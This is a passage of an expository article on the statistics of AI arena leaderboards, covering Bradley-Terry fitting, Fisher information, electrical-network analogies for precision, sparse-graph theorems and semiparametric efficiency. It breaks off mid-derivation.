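# Estimating the strengths of AI models from sparse and unevenly sampled arena votes

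## How does an arena turn votes into model scores?

An arena leaderboard ranks AI models by human preference. Visitors to a website type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model. The best-known site is Arena, which LMSYS, an academic research group, opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 4,700 valid votes after about a week. The project became a company in 2025, used the name LMArena for a while, and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Each leaderboard uses only a fraction of those votes. Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on the text leaderboard of 22 November.

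The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and even with nine million votes, most of those pairs meet rarely or never. Some models have two hundred times as many votes as others. Anyone who reads a score off such a board should want to know how precise it is and whether it estimates the right quantity. More votes reduce the random error in an estimate, but they don't change the quantity being estimated, which may be the wrong one.

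### One battle

In each comparison, called a battle, the user submits a prompt, Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, and the user votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. In the original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an undecided user could keep chatting with both models or choose "tie" or "both are bad". Only the names of the two models and a number for the result enter the statistics. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on a public set of Arena votes, gives the coding as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs, so each vote depends on the particular prompt as well as the quality of the two models.

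Arena discards votes that users cast after learning the models' names, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records several further filters. One removes some votes on prompts that many people submit, which discards around 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and a third drops users with statistically odd voting patterns. According to the changelog, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and has counted the votes from these battles since May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder. The votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added correction terms for both biases to the regression on its text board and three others.

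### The Bradley-Terry model

The regression at the centre of all this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a single number, its strength $\theta_i$, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends on the two strengths through the logistic function:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

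The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, and the formula amounts to saying that the logarithm of the odds of *i* beating *j* equals $\theta_i - \theta_j$. That difference is the gap between the two models. (Some authors reserve "strength" for $e^{\theta_i}$ and call $\theta_i$ the utility.)

This strong assumption reduces the number of unknowns on the text board from 90,951, one win probability for each pair of models, to 426. However, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

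There are 426 unknowns rather than 427 because votes carry information only about differences in strength. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every win probability unchanged, so no number of votes could be used to distinguish the two sets of strengths. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero by convention, either by making all strengths sum to zero or by setting one chosen model's strength to zero. The choice changes nothing about the models, but it does change the reported scores and their uncertainties. If one model is fixed at zero, its score shows no uncertainty, and the uncertainty appears in the other models' scores instead. Because a score is a position relative to the other models in the same fit, a 1,500 on one board need not mean the same thing as a 1,500 on another.

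Arena publishes strengths on a scale that comes from chess. The Elo rating system sets 400 points equal to odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and a constant added to every score puts the leaders near 1,500. On 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. Seven points is a gap of 7 / 174 = 0.040, and the logistic formula turns that into a win probability of 51.0%. So the leader should win about 51 battles in a hundred against the runner-up, if a tie counts as half a win. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, the gap is 222 points, or 1.28 units, and the win probability is 78%. (Where Arena adjusts a board for the style of answers, these percentages apply to answers that are alike in style.)

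### Fitting the strengths

To estimate the strengths, Arena uses maximum likelihood: it picks the strengths under which the votes that users actually cast would have been most probable. Write $y_t$ for the outcome of battle *t* and $p_t$ for the win probability that a given set of strengths implies for it. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_t \left[\, y_t \ln p_t + (1 - y_t) \ln (1 - p_t) \,\right]$$

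Differentiating with respect to $\theta_i$ leaves only the battles in which model *i* took part, and each contributes simply $y_t - p_t$, the result minus its expectation. At the maximum these contributions sum to zero, so for every model

$$\underbrace{\sum_j w_{ij}}_{\text{observed wins}} = \underbrace{\sum_j n_{ij}\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j)}}}_{\text{expected wins}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between *i* and *j* and $w_{ij}$ the number that *i* won. The fit raises or lowers strengths until each model's expected number of wins equals the number it really has.

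If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the fitted win probability is 0.6 and the gap between their scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, or 70 points. With hundreds of models, each model's equation depends on the other models' scores, so a computer solves the equations together. Given the schedule of battles, the results enter a model's equation only through its total number of wins, so it makes no difference which opponents it beat. The right-hand side of the equation accounts for the strength of its opponents, so two models with equal totals get different scores if one had a harder schedule.

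Sometimes the equations have no finite solution. If a model has won every battle, for example, no finite strength is high enough to make its expected wins equal its actual wins. A finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. Fang and colleagues cite this condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. If the data don't meet it, an analyst can add a small penalty on extreme strengths, which always gives a finite solution.

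Arena first reported Elo scores, which are adjusted after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Chiang and colleagues say the platform switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better for statistical estimation. The plain Bradley-Terry fit uses all votes at once and ignores their order. Arena's current version also gives more weight to battles between rarely sampled models.

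### What one vote is worth

Some votes carry more information than others. The standard measure is Fisher information, which for a single vote is the variance of that vote's contribution to the equations above. The contribution is $y - p$, where *y* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

$$I = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The second form shows that information peaks at 1/4 when *p* is one half and falls on either side. When the result is easy to predict, as when a 2026 model beats one from 2023, the vote adds little information about how far apart the models are.

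| Gap in Arena points | Win probability | Fisher information of one vote | Votes that equal 100 votes on an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

The decline is gentle at first, so matches can be uneven and still be useful. Beyond 400 points, measuring a gap takes many more votes. Chiang and colleagues report that the platform was already steering votes towards pairs of models with similar performance in early 2024.

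Information adds up over independent votes, and in large samples the variance of an estimated gap is one divided by the total information. In the example of 60 wins out of 100, the total is 100 × 0.24 = 24, so the standard error is 1/√24 = 0.204 units, or 35 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, is 70 ± 70 points, so 100 votes split 60 to 40 are barely enough to establish which model is ahead.

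If an arena collected votes many times under the same conditions and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the target, which is the number the estimate approaches as votes accumulate. The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for any difference between the target and what readers take the score to mean.

### The pipeline in late 2026

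LMArena released the software behind its boards as Arena-Rank, an open-source package that fits the Bradley-Terry model, applies the weights and adds terms for style where a board needs them. It runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced, partly because of a change in how it computes confidence intervals. Until July 2025, Arena used bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times, refitting the model each time and measuring the spread of the scores. Arena now uses a formula from large-sample theory that needs only one fit, and it found that the two methods give nearly identical intervals. In the sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53.

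The formula above gives a rough estimate of how wide such intervals should be on the real board. If a model fights *n* battles, all of them even matches against opponents whose strengths are already known, the half-width is 1.96 × 174 × 2/√n, or about 681/√n points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the board, and at 1,000 votes the interval is about ±22 points.

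In Arena's table of votes per model, the top entry has 4,273 votes and a reported interval of ±10, which matches the yardstick. The sixth entry has 84,375 votes, about twenty times as many, and an interval of ±3 where the yardstick gives ±2.3. Intervals vary more further down the rankings. In a version of the board that leaves out ties, Arena lists one model with 595 votes and an interval of ±33, and another with 133,332 votes and ±5, where the yardstick gives less than ±2. A different model on the same list has an interval of ±3 from only 91,037 votes. Precision evidently depends not only on the number of votes but also on which opponents a model faced, how precisely the votes determine those opponents' scores, and how much weight each battle received. Arena observed wider intervals once it began to reweight battles. Boards for single categories of prompt have even fewer votes. On one of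 them, Arena lists the leading model with 605 votes and an interval of ±25.

### Few votes and no possible votes

If the nine million text votes were spread evenly across all 90,951 pairs, each pair would have about 100. By the same calculation, 100 votes would determine the gap between two models only to within 68 points, nearly ten times the top model's lead over the next. Arena's intervals are much narrower because the Bradley-Terry model pools the evidence, so each battle helps estimate the gaps between a model and all the others, including those it has never faced. The precision of the scores therefore comes partly from the votes and partly from the assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength.

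How much a pair's estimate relies on the assumption depends on why the pair has so few votes. Each pair has a sampling probability, the chance that Arena shows it in a given battle. For a new model, that probability may be small against any particular opponent, but it is above zero, so votes will accumulate and one could eventually check the fitted gap against the pair's own record. For other pairs, the probability is exactly zero. A model that Arena has retired from battles can never meet one released afterwards, and two unreleased models cannot meet because Arena's policy puts at least one publicly available model in every battle. The leaderboard still implies a win probability for these pairs, and it can look as precise as any other, but no vote will ever test it directly.

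According to Arena's policy page, the reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Narrow confidence intervals cannot support this claim, because they would be just as narrow around a wrong number. A precise score may therefore still not measure what the leaderboard is meant to measure.

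## What do the votes say about two models that never met?

The Bradley-Terry model compares two models that never met through the opponents they share. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, B wins 70% of its battles against C, and A and C have never met. The gap between A and C is then the sum of the two gaps that users did vote on:

$$\theta_A - \theta_C = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\theta_B - \theta_C)$$

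Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. A's odds against B are 1.5 and B's odds against C are 2.33, so A's estimated odds against C are their product, 3.5, which is a win probability of 78%. If A and C have no opponent in common, the odds can be multiplied along a longer path of opponents, with one factor for each link.

The 78% depends entirely on the assumption that differences in strength add up along the path. Users might actually prefer C to A, forming a cycle, and no number of votes on A–B and B–C would show it. A second path between A and C allows a partial check, which isn't possible in a simple chain of models. If A and C have both met D as well, the path through D gives another estimate of the same gap, and a large disagreement between the two estimates is evidence against the assumption.

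### When the fit has no answer

Even under the assumption, the votes may not determine a score. Ford's condition for a finite and unique estimate is that every group of models includes one that has beaten a model outside the group. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) give an equivalent condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. A chain of wins must lead from every model to every other, with each model in the chain having beaten the next. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it links the two models in both directions.

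If an arena replaced all its models overnight, no old model would have met a new one, and the comparison graph would be in two pieces. Adding any constant, such as 5, to the strength of every new model would change no win probability for any pair that had met, so the likelihood would stay the same and the fit would have infinitely many solutions. The gaps within each group could still be estimated, but the gap between an old and a new model could be anything, however many votes came in. Keeping one old model in service for a few hundred battles would fix this, though every comparison of old with new would then depend on that one model.

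An undefeated model has no finite estimate either, and a new model can be undefeated by luck. A model that wins 80% of its battles in the long run has about a 1% chance of winning its first 20 and a negligible chance of winning its first 1,000.

Software may still print a score when no maximum likelihood estimate exists. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, warn that the usual fitting procedures then converge slowly or not at all, and that when they reach their iteration limit, a missing estimate is usually the reason. The printed score depends on where the program stopped. They propose checking the chains of wins first. If chains run both ways between two models, the first model's estimated win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If chains run only from the first to the second, the estimate is exactly 1, as it is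 for the undefeated newcomer against every other model. If no chain runs either way, as between the old roster and the new, every probability from 0 to 1 fits the votes equally well.

### From vote counts to electrical resistance

When the estimate does exist, its precision depends on the whole comparison graph. Give each pair the weight $c_{ij} = n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, which is the number of battles times the Fisher information of each. Let $s_i$ be model *i*'s surplus, the number of wins it has beyond what the true strengths predict, and let $e_i$ be the error in its estimated strength. The fit makes expected wins equal observed wins, so the errors have to absorb the surpluses. For small errors this means

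$$s_i \approx \sum_j c_{ij}\,(e_i - e_j), \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad s \approx L e$$

The matrix *L* is the weighted graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entry for model *i* is the sum of that model's weights, and its entry for a pair *i*, *j* is $-c_{ij}$.

The surpluses come from chance. The variance of $s_i$ is the sum of model *i*'s weights, and because every win for *i* is a loss for *j*, the covariance of $s_i$ and $s_j$ is $-c_{ij}$. These are the entries of *L* again, so *L* is also the covariance matrix of the surpluses. Solving for the errors gives $e \approx L^{+}s$, where $L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes *L* once the strengths sum to zero. The covariance matrix of the errors is then $L^{+} L L^{+} = L^{+}$, and the variance of a gap is

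$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j) \approx L^{+}_{ii} + L^{+}_{jj} - 2L^{+}_{ij}$$

The same expression gives the effective resistance between two points of an electrical network, an analogy that *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) sets out in full. Each link becomes a wire with conductance $c_{ij}$, so a pair with more information has less resistance. If one unit of current enters at *i* and leaves at *j*, Kirchhoff's law (the current into a point equals the current out of it) gives the same equations, with voltages in place of errors. The voltage difference between *i* and *j* is then the variance of their gap.

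The rules for circuits therefore apply to votes. Resistances in a row add up, and for wires side by side the conductances add up. Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which Han and colleagues also use, says that an extra wire never raises the resistance between any two points. Extra votes on one pair thus never make the gap between another pair less precise. (This holds for the plain fit. Weighting the battles, as Arena does, changes the formula.)

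### A chain of four models

Take four equally strong models, A, B, C and D, with 400 votes on each of the links A–B, B–C and C–D and none on any other pair. Every vote carries information 1/4, so each link has conductance 100 and resistance 0.01, and the Laplacian is

$$L = 100\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard error of the A–B gap is √0.01 = 0.1 units, or 17 points. A and D are three links apart, so the variance of their gap is 0.03 and the standard error is 30 points. Adding 400 direct A–D votes creates a second route between them. The direct route has a conductance (inverse variance) of 100 and the old route has 33, for a total of 133, which lowers the standard error to 15 points.

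| Gap | Standard error in the chain | After 400 extra votes on A–D | After 400 extra votes on B–C instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| B–C | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| A–C | 25 | 17 | 21 |
| A–D | 30 | 15 | 27 |

The extra A–D votes make the estimate of every gap more precise, including A–B, which received no new votes. The average variance over all six pairs halves, although the total number of votes rises by only a third. Adding the same 400 votes to B–C instead would cut the average variance by a fifth.

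Uneven matches also increase the error along a path, which is one reason to match models of similar strength. If one model is 400 points stronger than another, 400 direct votes give a conductance of only 33 and a standard error of 30 points, the same as for the whole chain from A to D. If the gap is 800 points, an indirect comparison is more precise than a direct one. 400 direct votes give a standard error of 88 points, while 200 votes between each of the two models and a third one halfway between them in strength give 60.

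The circuit also shows how much a pair's estimate depends on other models. In the ring, the direct wire carries three quarters of the current between A and D, so the A–D votes have 75% of the weight in the estimated gap and the route through B and C has 25%. For a pair that never met, the direct share is zero. By a standard theorem on resistor networks, the direct shares of all links add up to the number of models minus one, which is 426 for a board of 427 models. If all 90,951 pairs had met, the average pair's own votes would have about half a percent of the weight in its estimated gap. If only a tenth had met, they would have just under 5%. On a board of that size, the average pair that has met therefore relies on third models almost as heavily as a pair that hasn't.

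### How many opponents does each model need?

The variance formula is an approximation for small errors, so we need to prove when the errors are small. This is easy if the number of models stays fixed. Han and colleagues note that a connected graph is enough, provided the number of votes on every link keeps growing, and cite the theorem in Han, Lu and Xu (2026), *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. But an arena keeps adding models, and each one adds another unknown strength to estimate. Statisticians therefore study what happens as the number of models *n* grows while most pairs have few votes or none. They try to prove two properties. Uniform consistency means that the largest error among all the gaps shrinks to zero. Asymptotic normality means that the distribution of the error in a gap, divided by its standard error, approaches a bell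 curve, which justifies an interval of 1.96 standard errors each way.

The review by Fang and colleagues starts with Simons and Yao, who proved both properties in 1999 for the case in which every pair of models meets. In 2012 Yan and colleagues allowed a fixed graph with missing pairs, as long as paths of two or three links joined the models, according to *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025). Later work mostly assumed a random graph in which each pair meets with the same probability *p*, so that each of the *n* models has about *np* opponents. If *np* is below log *n*, such a graph splits into disconnected groups, and no method can work below that limit. Han, Ye, Tan and Chen got close to the limit for consistency in 2020, and Chen, Gao and Zhang reached it, up to a constant, in 2022.

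Normality was harder to prove. The review credits the breakthrough to Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*. Their theorem requires *np* to grow faster than (log *n*)<sup>3/2</sup>. The proof shows that the error in a model's estimated strength is approximately its surplus of wins divided by the information in its own battles, as if the strengths of its opponents were known. This is why the simple yardstick for one model's interval works on a dense and even board.

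| Theorem | What it proves | Opponents per model must outgrow | Value for 427 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Ye, Tan and Chen | consistency | (log *n*)<sup>3</sup> | 222 |
| Han, Ye, Tan and Chen | normality | *n*<sup>9/10</sup>, up to powers of log *n* | 233 |
| Chen, Gao and Zhang | consistency | a constant times log *n* | 6 times the constant |
| Gao and colleagues | normality | (log *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> | 15 |

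The last column is only a guide, because the theorems describe rates of growth and leave the constants open.

A real arena doesn't draw all pairs with equal probability. The review lists Gao and colleagues' theorem under homogeneous graphs, but a remark in the original paper extends it to unequal probabilities if the largest is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. Arena doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because some of its pairs have zero probability of being drawn. In *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020), Han, Xu and Chen proved consistency for a broader class of sparse graphs, including those with clusters of models that seldom meet. Fang and colleagues still listed a unified theory for uneven graphs as an open problem in September 2026, and three of the review's four authors published one in October.

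### A theorem for uneven graphs

The new theorem by Han and colleagues takes the graph as given, with whatever links it has. Besides the resistance $R_{ij}$ between two models it uses the spectral gap $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This number is zero when the graph is in pieces and small when only a few votes tie some group of models to the rest. In the example above it is 59 for the chain and 200 for the ring. If $\lambda_2$ grows faster than (log *n*)², then with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$ every gap satisfies

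$$\left|\text{error in the gap}\right| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{e^{\kappa} R_{ij} \log n} \;+\; \frac{e^{\kappa} (\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

where ≲ hides a constant. The first term is the random error of that particular pair. The second is a bound on what the small-error approximation leaves out, and it's the same for all pairs, so the most weakly attached models affect the guarantee for everyone.

The guarantee requires κ, the distance between the strongest and weakest models, to stay bounded as models join. Its exponential is the best model's odds of beating the worst. A board that spans 800 points has $e^{\kappa} = 100$, which weakens the guarantee considerably. Bong and Rinaldo don't need this assumption to show that the estimate exists. On any graph with a spectral gap $\lambda_2$ of at least 2 log *n*, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√*n*. For 427 models, the required gap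 is 12 and the failure probability is at most 10%.

All these theorems also assume that the votes are independent and that the schedule doesn't depend on their results. They cover the model without correction terms. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) adds terms such as a home advantage, which corresponds to Arena's correction for the answer on the left. The estimated strengths remain consistent and asymptotically normal when each pair has a bounded number of comparisons, but the estimated size of the advantage has a bias that the analyst has to remove.

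For normality, Han and colleagues also require $\lambda_2^2 R_{ij}$ to grow faster than (log *n*)⁴. This condition is hardest to meet for the pairs with the most votes, because their resistance is lowest. Their random error can become so small that the remaining bias is no longer negligible by comparison.

Han and colleagues give an example, found by GPT-6, of two heavily voted models that never met. One is somewhat stronger than a large field of $n-2$ equal models, the other is somewhat weaker, and the gap between them is 241 points. Both have met every model in the field *m* times, and there are no other battles. The estimated gap then has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{(n-2)m}$ and is too large by $3/(4m)$ on average. With 427 models and *m* = 40, each of the two has 17,000 votes, the standard error is 4.0 points and the bias is 3.3. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only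 about 87% of the time. The bias arises because each model in the field has just 80 votes, which leaves its strength uncertain, and the curve of the logistic function turns these uncertainties into small errors in the same direction. Adding more such models reduces the random error but not the bias. If every model in the field had 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for the board, the bias would be a quarter of a point. The problem therefore affects boards with few votes per model, such as those for single categories, more than the main board.

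The same researchers showed the effect in a simulation with a less artificial graph. They picked 20 of 8,192 objects and raised the probability that any two of them would meet from under 1% to 80%. The average error in the estimated gaps among the 20 fell from 0.34 units to 0.039, or from 59 points to 7, but the coverage of the intervals for those gaps dropped well below 95%. For pairs outside the group, coverage stayed close to 95%.

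The theorem's conditions may be stricter than practice requires. Han and colleagues took the schedule of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches, in which only 11% of pairs met. They treated the fitted strengths as the truth, simulated new results 1,000 times, and computed 95% intervals for nine pairs of players, including four pairs that had never met. The intervals contained the true gap between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time, and the part of the error that the approximation ignores was at most about a tenth of the standard error. So an interval can be reliable for a pair that never met, even on a very uneven graph. But the simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the experiment tests the arithmetic of indirect comparison and doesn't show whether real players' strengths are additive, as the model assumes.

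### Equal totals, unequal precision

Han and colleagues prove that if no pair meets more than once and the graph is well connected, the resistance between two models is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of battles model *i* has fought. When the matches are even, the variance is about four times this resistance. The number of battles each model has fought is then nearly all one needs to know, and who met whom hardly matters, because the current spreads over many routes.

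Which models meet matters a great deal when a few pairings carry most of the votes. Suppose two new models, X and Y, join a board whose older models already have precise scores, and each gets 1,000 votes in even matches. If all of these votes come from battles against older models, the standard error is 11 points for the gap between X and the older models and 16 points for the gap between X and Y. If X and Y instead meet each other 900 times and each has only 100 battles against older models, the standard error is 25 points for the gap between X and the older models and 11 points for the gap between X and Y. With this second schedule, X and Y would need about five times as many votes, in the same proportions, to be compared with the older models as precisely as under the first. Vote totals per model don't show this difference, because X and Y have 1,000 votes each under both schedules.

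## What does it mean for a score estimate to be efficient?

All of these standard errors are for maximum likelihood estimates. Another method might be more precise with the same votes, and efficiency theory shows how much more precision is possible. Any set of assumptions about the data implies an efficiency bound, which is the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can have. An estimator that reaches the bound is efficient. The theory is semiparametric when the unknowns include both a finite list of numbers, such as the strengths, and something too complicated to describe with such a list, such as the process that decides which models are paired on which prompts.

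Suppose for now that the number of models stays fixed while the number of votes *n* grows, and that the arena draws every battle independently with the same sampling probabilities.

### Why the sampling probabilities drop out

The record of one battle consists of a pair of models and a vote. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the sampling probability of the pair *i*, *j*, and $p_{ij}$ the Bradley-Terry probability that *i* wins. Ties aside, the probability of the record is a product:

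$$\underbrace{\pi_{ij}}_{\text{the pair}} \times \underbrace{p_{ij}^{\,y}\,(1-p_{ij})^{1-y}}_{\text{the vote, given the pair}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which only the second term contains the strengths, so the first term disappears when we differentiate with respect to a strength. The equations for the strengths are therefore the same whether the arena draws all pairs equally often or draws some a hundred times as often as others, and we can solve them without knowing the sampling probabilities. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) builds its theory on this factorisation.

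An unknown like this, which affects the data but isn't of interest itself, is called a nuisance. A nuisance can make an estimate less precise without biasing it. In a regression, for example, the estimate of the slope is usually less precise when the intercept is also unknown.

Whether this happens depends on a correlation. The score function of an unknown is the derivative of the log-probability of one record with respect to that unknown. (It has nothing to do with the scores on a leaderboard.) If the strengths change in some direction *h*, with model *i*'s strength changing at the rate $h_i$, the score function is $(y-p_{ij})(h_i-h_j)$. If the sampling probabilities change, it is some function $g(i,j)$ of the pair alone. For any given pair, $y-p_{ij}$ averages to zero, so

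$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p_{ij})(h_i-h_j)\,g(i,j)\big]=0$$

The two score functions are uncorrelated in every direction, so knowing the sampling probabilities exactly would not make the estimated strengths any more precise. Li and colleagues checked this in a simulation where the most common models and tasks came up about ten times as often as the least common. Their efficient estimator had a median standard error of 0.372 and a coverage of 93.6%, whether they supplied the true probabilities or estimated them from the data.

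The nuisance is harmless only if the sampling probabilities don't depend on the strengths. Fang and colleagues point out that analysts usually assume this tacitly when they treat the votes as independent given the schedule. If an arena showed strong models more often, the choice of pairs would carry information about the strengths, and the first factor would no longer drop out. Even a harmless nuisance affects how precise the estimates can be, because the sampling probabilities determine how many votes each pair gets.

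### The bound for a single gap

With only two models, the score function for their gap is $y-p$, and its variance is the Fisher information $p(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other gives the efficient influence function:

$$\varphi(y)=\frac{y-p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is *n* times the amount by which one vote moves an efficient estimate. If A wins 60% of battles against B, a win for A contributes 0.4/0.24 = 1.67 and a loss contributes −0.6/0.24 = −2.5. The contributions average to zero and their variance is 1/0.24 = 4.17. Dividing this variance by the number of votes gives the bound on the variance of the estimated gap. For 100 votes the bound is 0.0417, which corresponds to the 35-point standard error found earlier.

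With more models, the strengths can change in many directions, and each direction has its own score function. Together these functions form the tangent space of the strengths, which has 426 dimensions for 427 models because a shift common to all models changes nothing. The efficient influence function for the gap between *a* and *b* is the member of this space whose covariance with each score function equals $h_a-h_b$, the rate at which the gap changes in that direction. Like every member of the space it has the form $(y-p_{ij})(H_i-H_j)$, and the condition on the covariances becomes

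$$\bar L H = e_a - e_b$$

where $e_a$ is the vector with a 1 for model *a* and zeros elsewhere, and $\bar L$ is the graph Laplacian with weights $\pi_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, the information that an average vote carries about each pair. This is the electrical circuit again, with the numbers $H_i$ as the voltages. The variance of the influence function is $V=H_a-H_b$, the effective resistance per vote, and the efficiency bound for *n* votes is *V*/*n*.

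If each of the four links in the ring of equal models A, B, C and D has sampling probability 1/4, each has conductance 1/16 and resistance 16. For the gap between A and D, three quarters of the current flows through the direct link, where the voltage drops by 12, and one quarter flows through B and C, where it drops by 4 on each link. Since $y-p$ is ±1/2, a direct vote between A and D contributes ±6 and any other vote ±2. The variance of these contributions is ¼ × 36 + ¾ × 4 = 12, so with 1,600 votes the bound is 12/1,600 = 0.0075, or a standard error of 15 points. Using only the 400 direct votes gives a variance of 0.01. That estimator is 75% efficient, so it needs a third more votes to reach the same precision.

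A worked example by Li and colleagues lets us calculate the bound for a much larger board, if all models are equally strong and all pairs are equally likely to be compared. With *d* models, *V* is then 4(*d* − 1), which is 1,704 for 427 models. With the 9.24 million votes on Arena's text board in November, the standard error of the gap between any two models would be 2.4 points and the 95% interval ±4.6 points. Under such a schedule, no analysis of the same votes could reliably detect a three-point lead without further assumptions.

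### Maximum likelihood already reaches the bound

The earlier calculation of the errors in the fitted strengths, $e \approx L^{+}s$, already contains the answer for maximum likelihood. Written out for one gap, it becomes

$$(\hat\theta_a-\hat\theta_b)-(\theta_a-\theta_b)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-p_t)\,(H_{i_t}-H_{j_t})$$

where $i_t$ and $j_t$ are the two models in battle *t*. The right-hand side is the average of the efficient influence function over the votes, so its variance is *V*/*n*. The plain Bradley-Terry fit is therefore efficient, and semiparametric theory has no better estimator to offer for a plain leaderboard. (Weighting the battles, as Arena does, gives up some of this efficiency.)

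The theory's standard method, the one-step estimator, confirms this. It starts from a first estimate and adds the average of the estimated influence function. If A has won 60 of 100 battles and the first estimate of the score difference is 0, the correction is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.4, close to the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.405. The first estimate has to be reasonably good, though, because the same step starting from 3 overshoots to −4.8. If the first estimate is the maximum likelihood fit, the correction is zero, because every model's expected wins already equal its actual wins under that fit.

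Gao and colleagues show that maximum likelihood keeps this advantage when the number of models grows and most pairs are never compared. Its total squared error over all strengths is the smallest possible, including the constant factor. The popular spectral method lacks this advantage. It uses the votes to define a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and it scores each model by how often the walk visits it. By Gao and colleagues' formulas, if a model has half its battles against equals and half against models 400 points stronger, its spectral score has 84% more variance than its maximum likelihood score. If the stronger opponents are instead 400 points weaker than the model, the variance is only 5% higher.

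Efficiency theory becomes more useful when the analyst is willing to assume more. In the earlier chain of four equal models, with 400 votes on each link, an analyst might know that B and C are equally strong. The tangent space then excludes directions in which their strengths differ, and the link between them no longer adds resistance. The variance bound for the gap between A and D falls from 0.03 to 0.02, which lowers the smallest achievable standard error from 30 points to 25. The plain fit doesn't use this information, so its standard error stays at 30 points and it is no longer efficient. The low-rank structure that Li and colleagues assume for a table of strengths by model and task works in the same way, by ruling out directions.

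### Three meanings of "semiparametric"

Papers on paired comparisons define efficiency with respect to at least three different unknowns. Li and colleagues treat the sampling distribution as unknown but keep the logistic curve that turns a score gap into a win probability.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the curve relating the strength gap to the win rate unknown. In its model, *i* beats *j* if the gap plus the effect of covariates, such as playing at home, exceeds a random noise term ε. Logistic noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, and normal noise gives an older model by Louis Thurstone. If the noise distribution is unknown, a 60% win rate doesn't determine the gap, because a small gap with little noise and a large gap with a lot of noise can give the same rate.

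Song and colleagues get around this with a special regressor, a continuous covariate *x* that varies from battle to battle. Its range must be wide enough to outweigh any gap and any noise. They fix its coefficient at 1, which means that they measure strengths in units of *x*, and convert each result into

$$y^{*}=\frac{y-\mathbf 1[x>0]}{f(x)}$$

where $\mathbf 1[x>0]$ is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the density of *x*. If *g* is the gap and there are no other covariates, then

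$$\mathbb{E}[y^{*}]=\int\big(P(\varepsilon<x+g)-\mathbf 1[x>0]\big)\,dx=g$$

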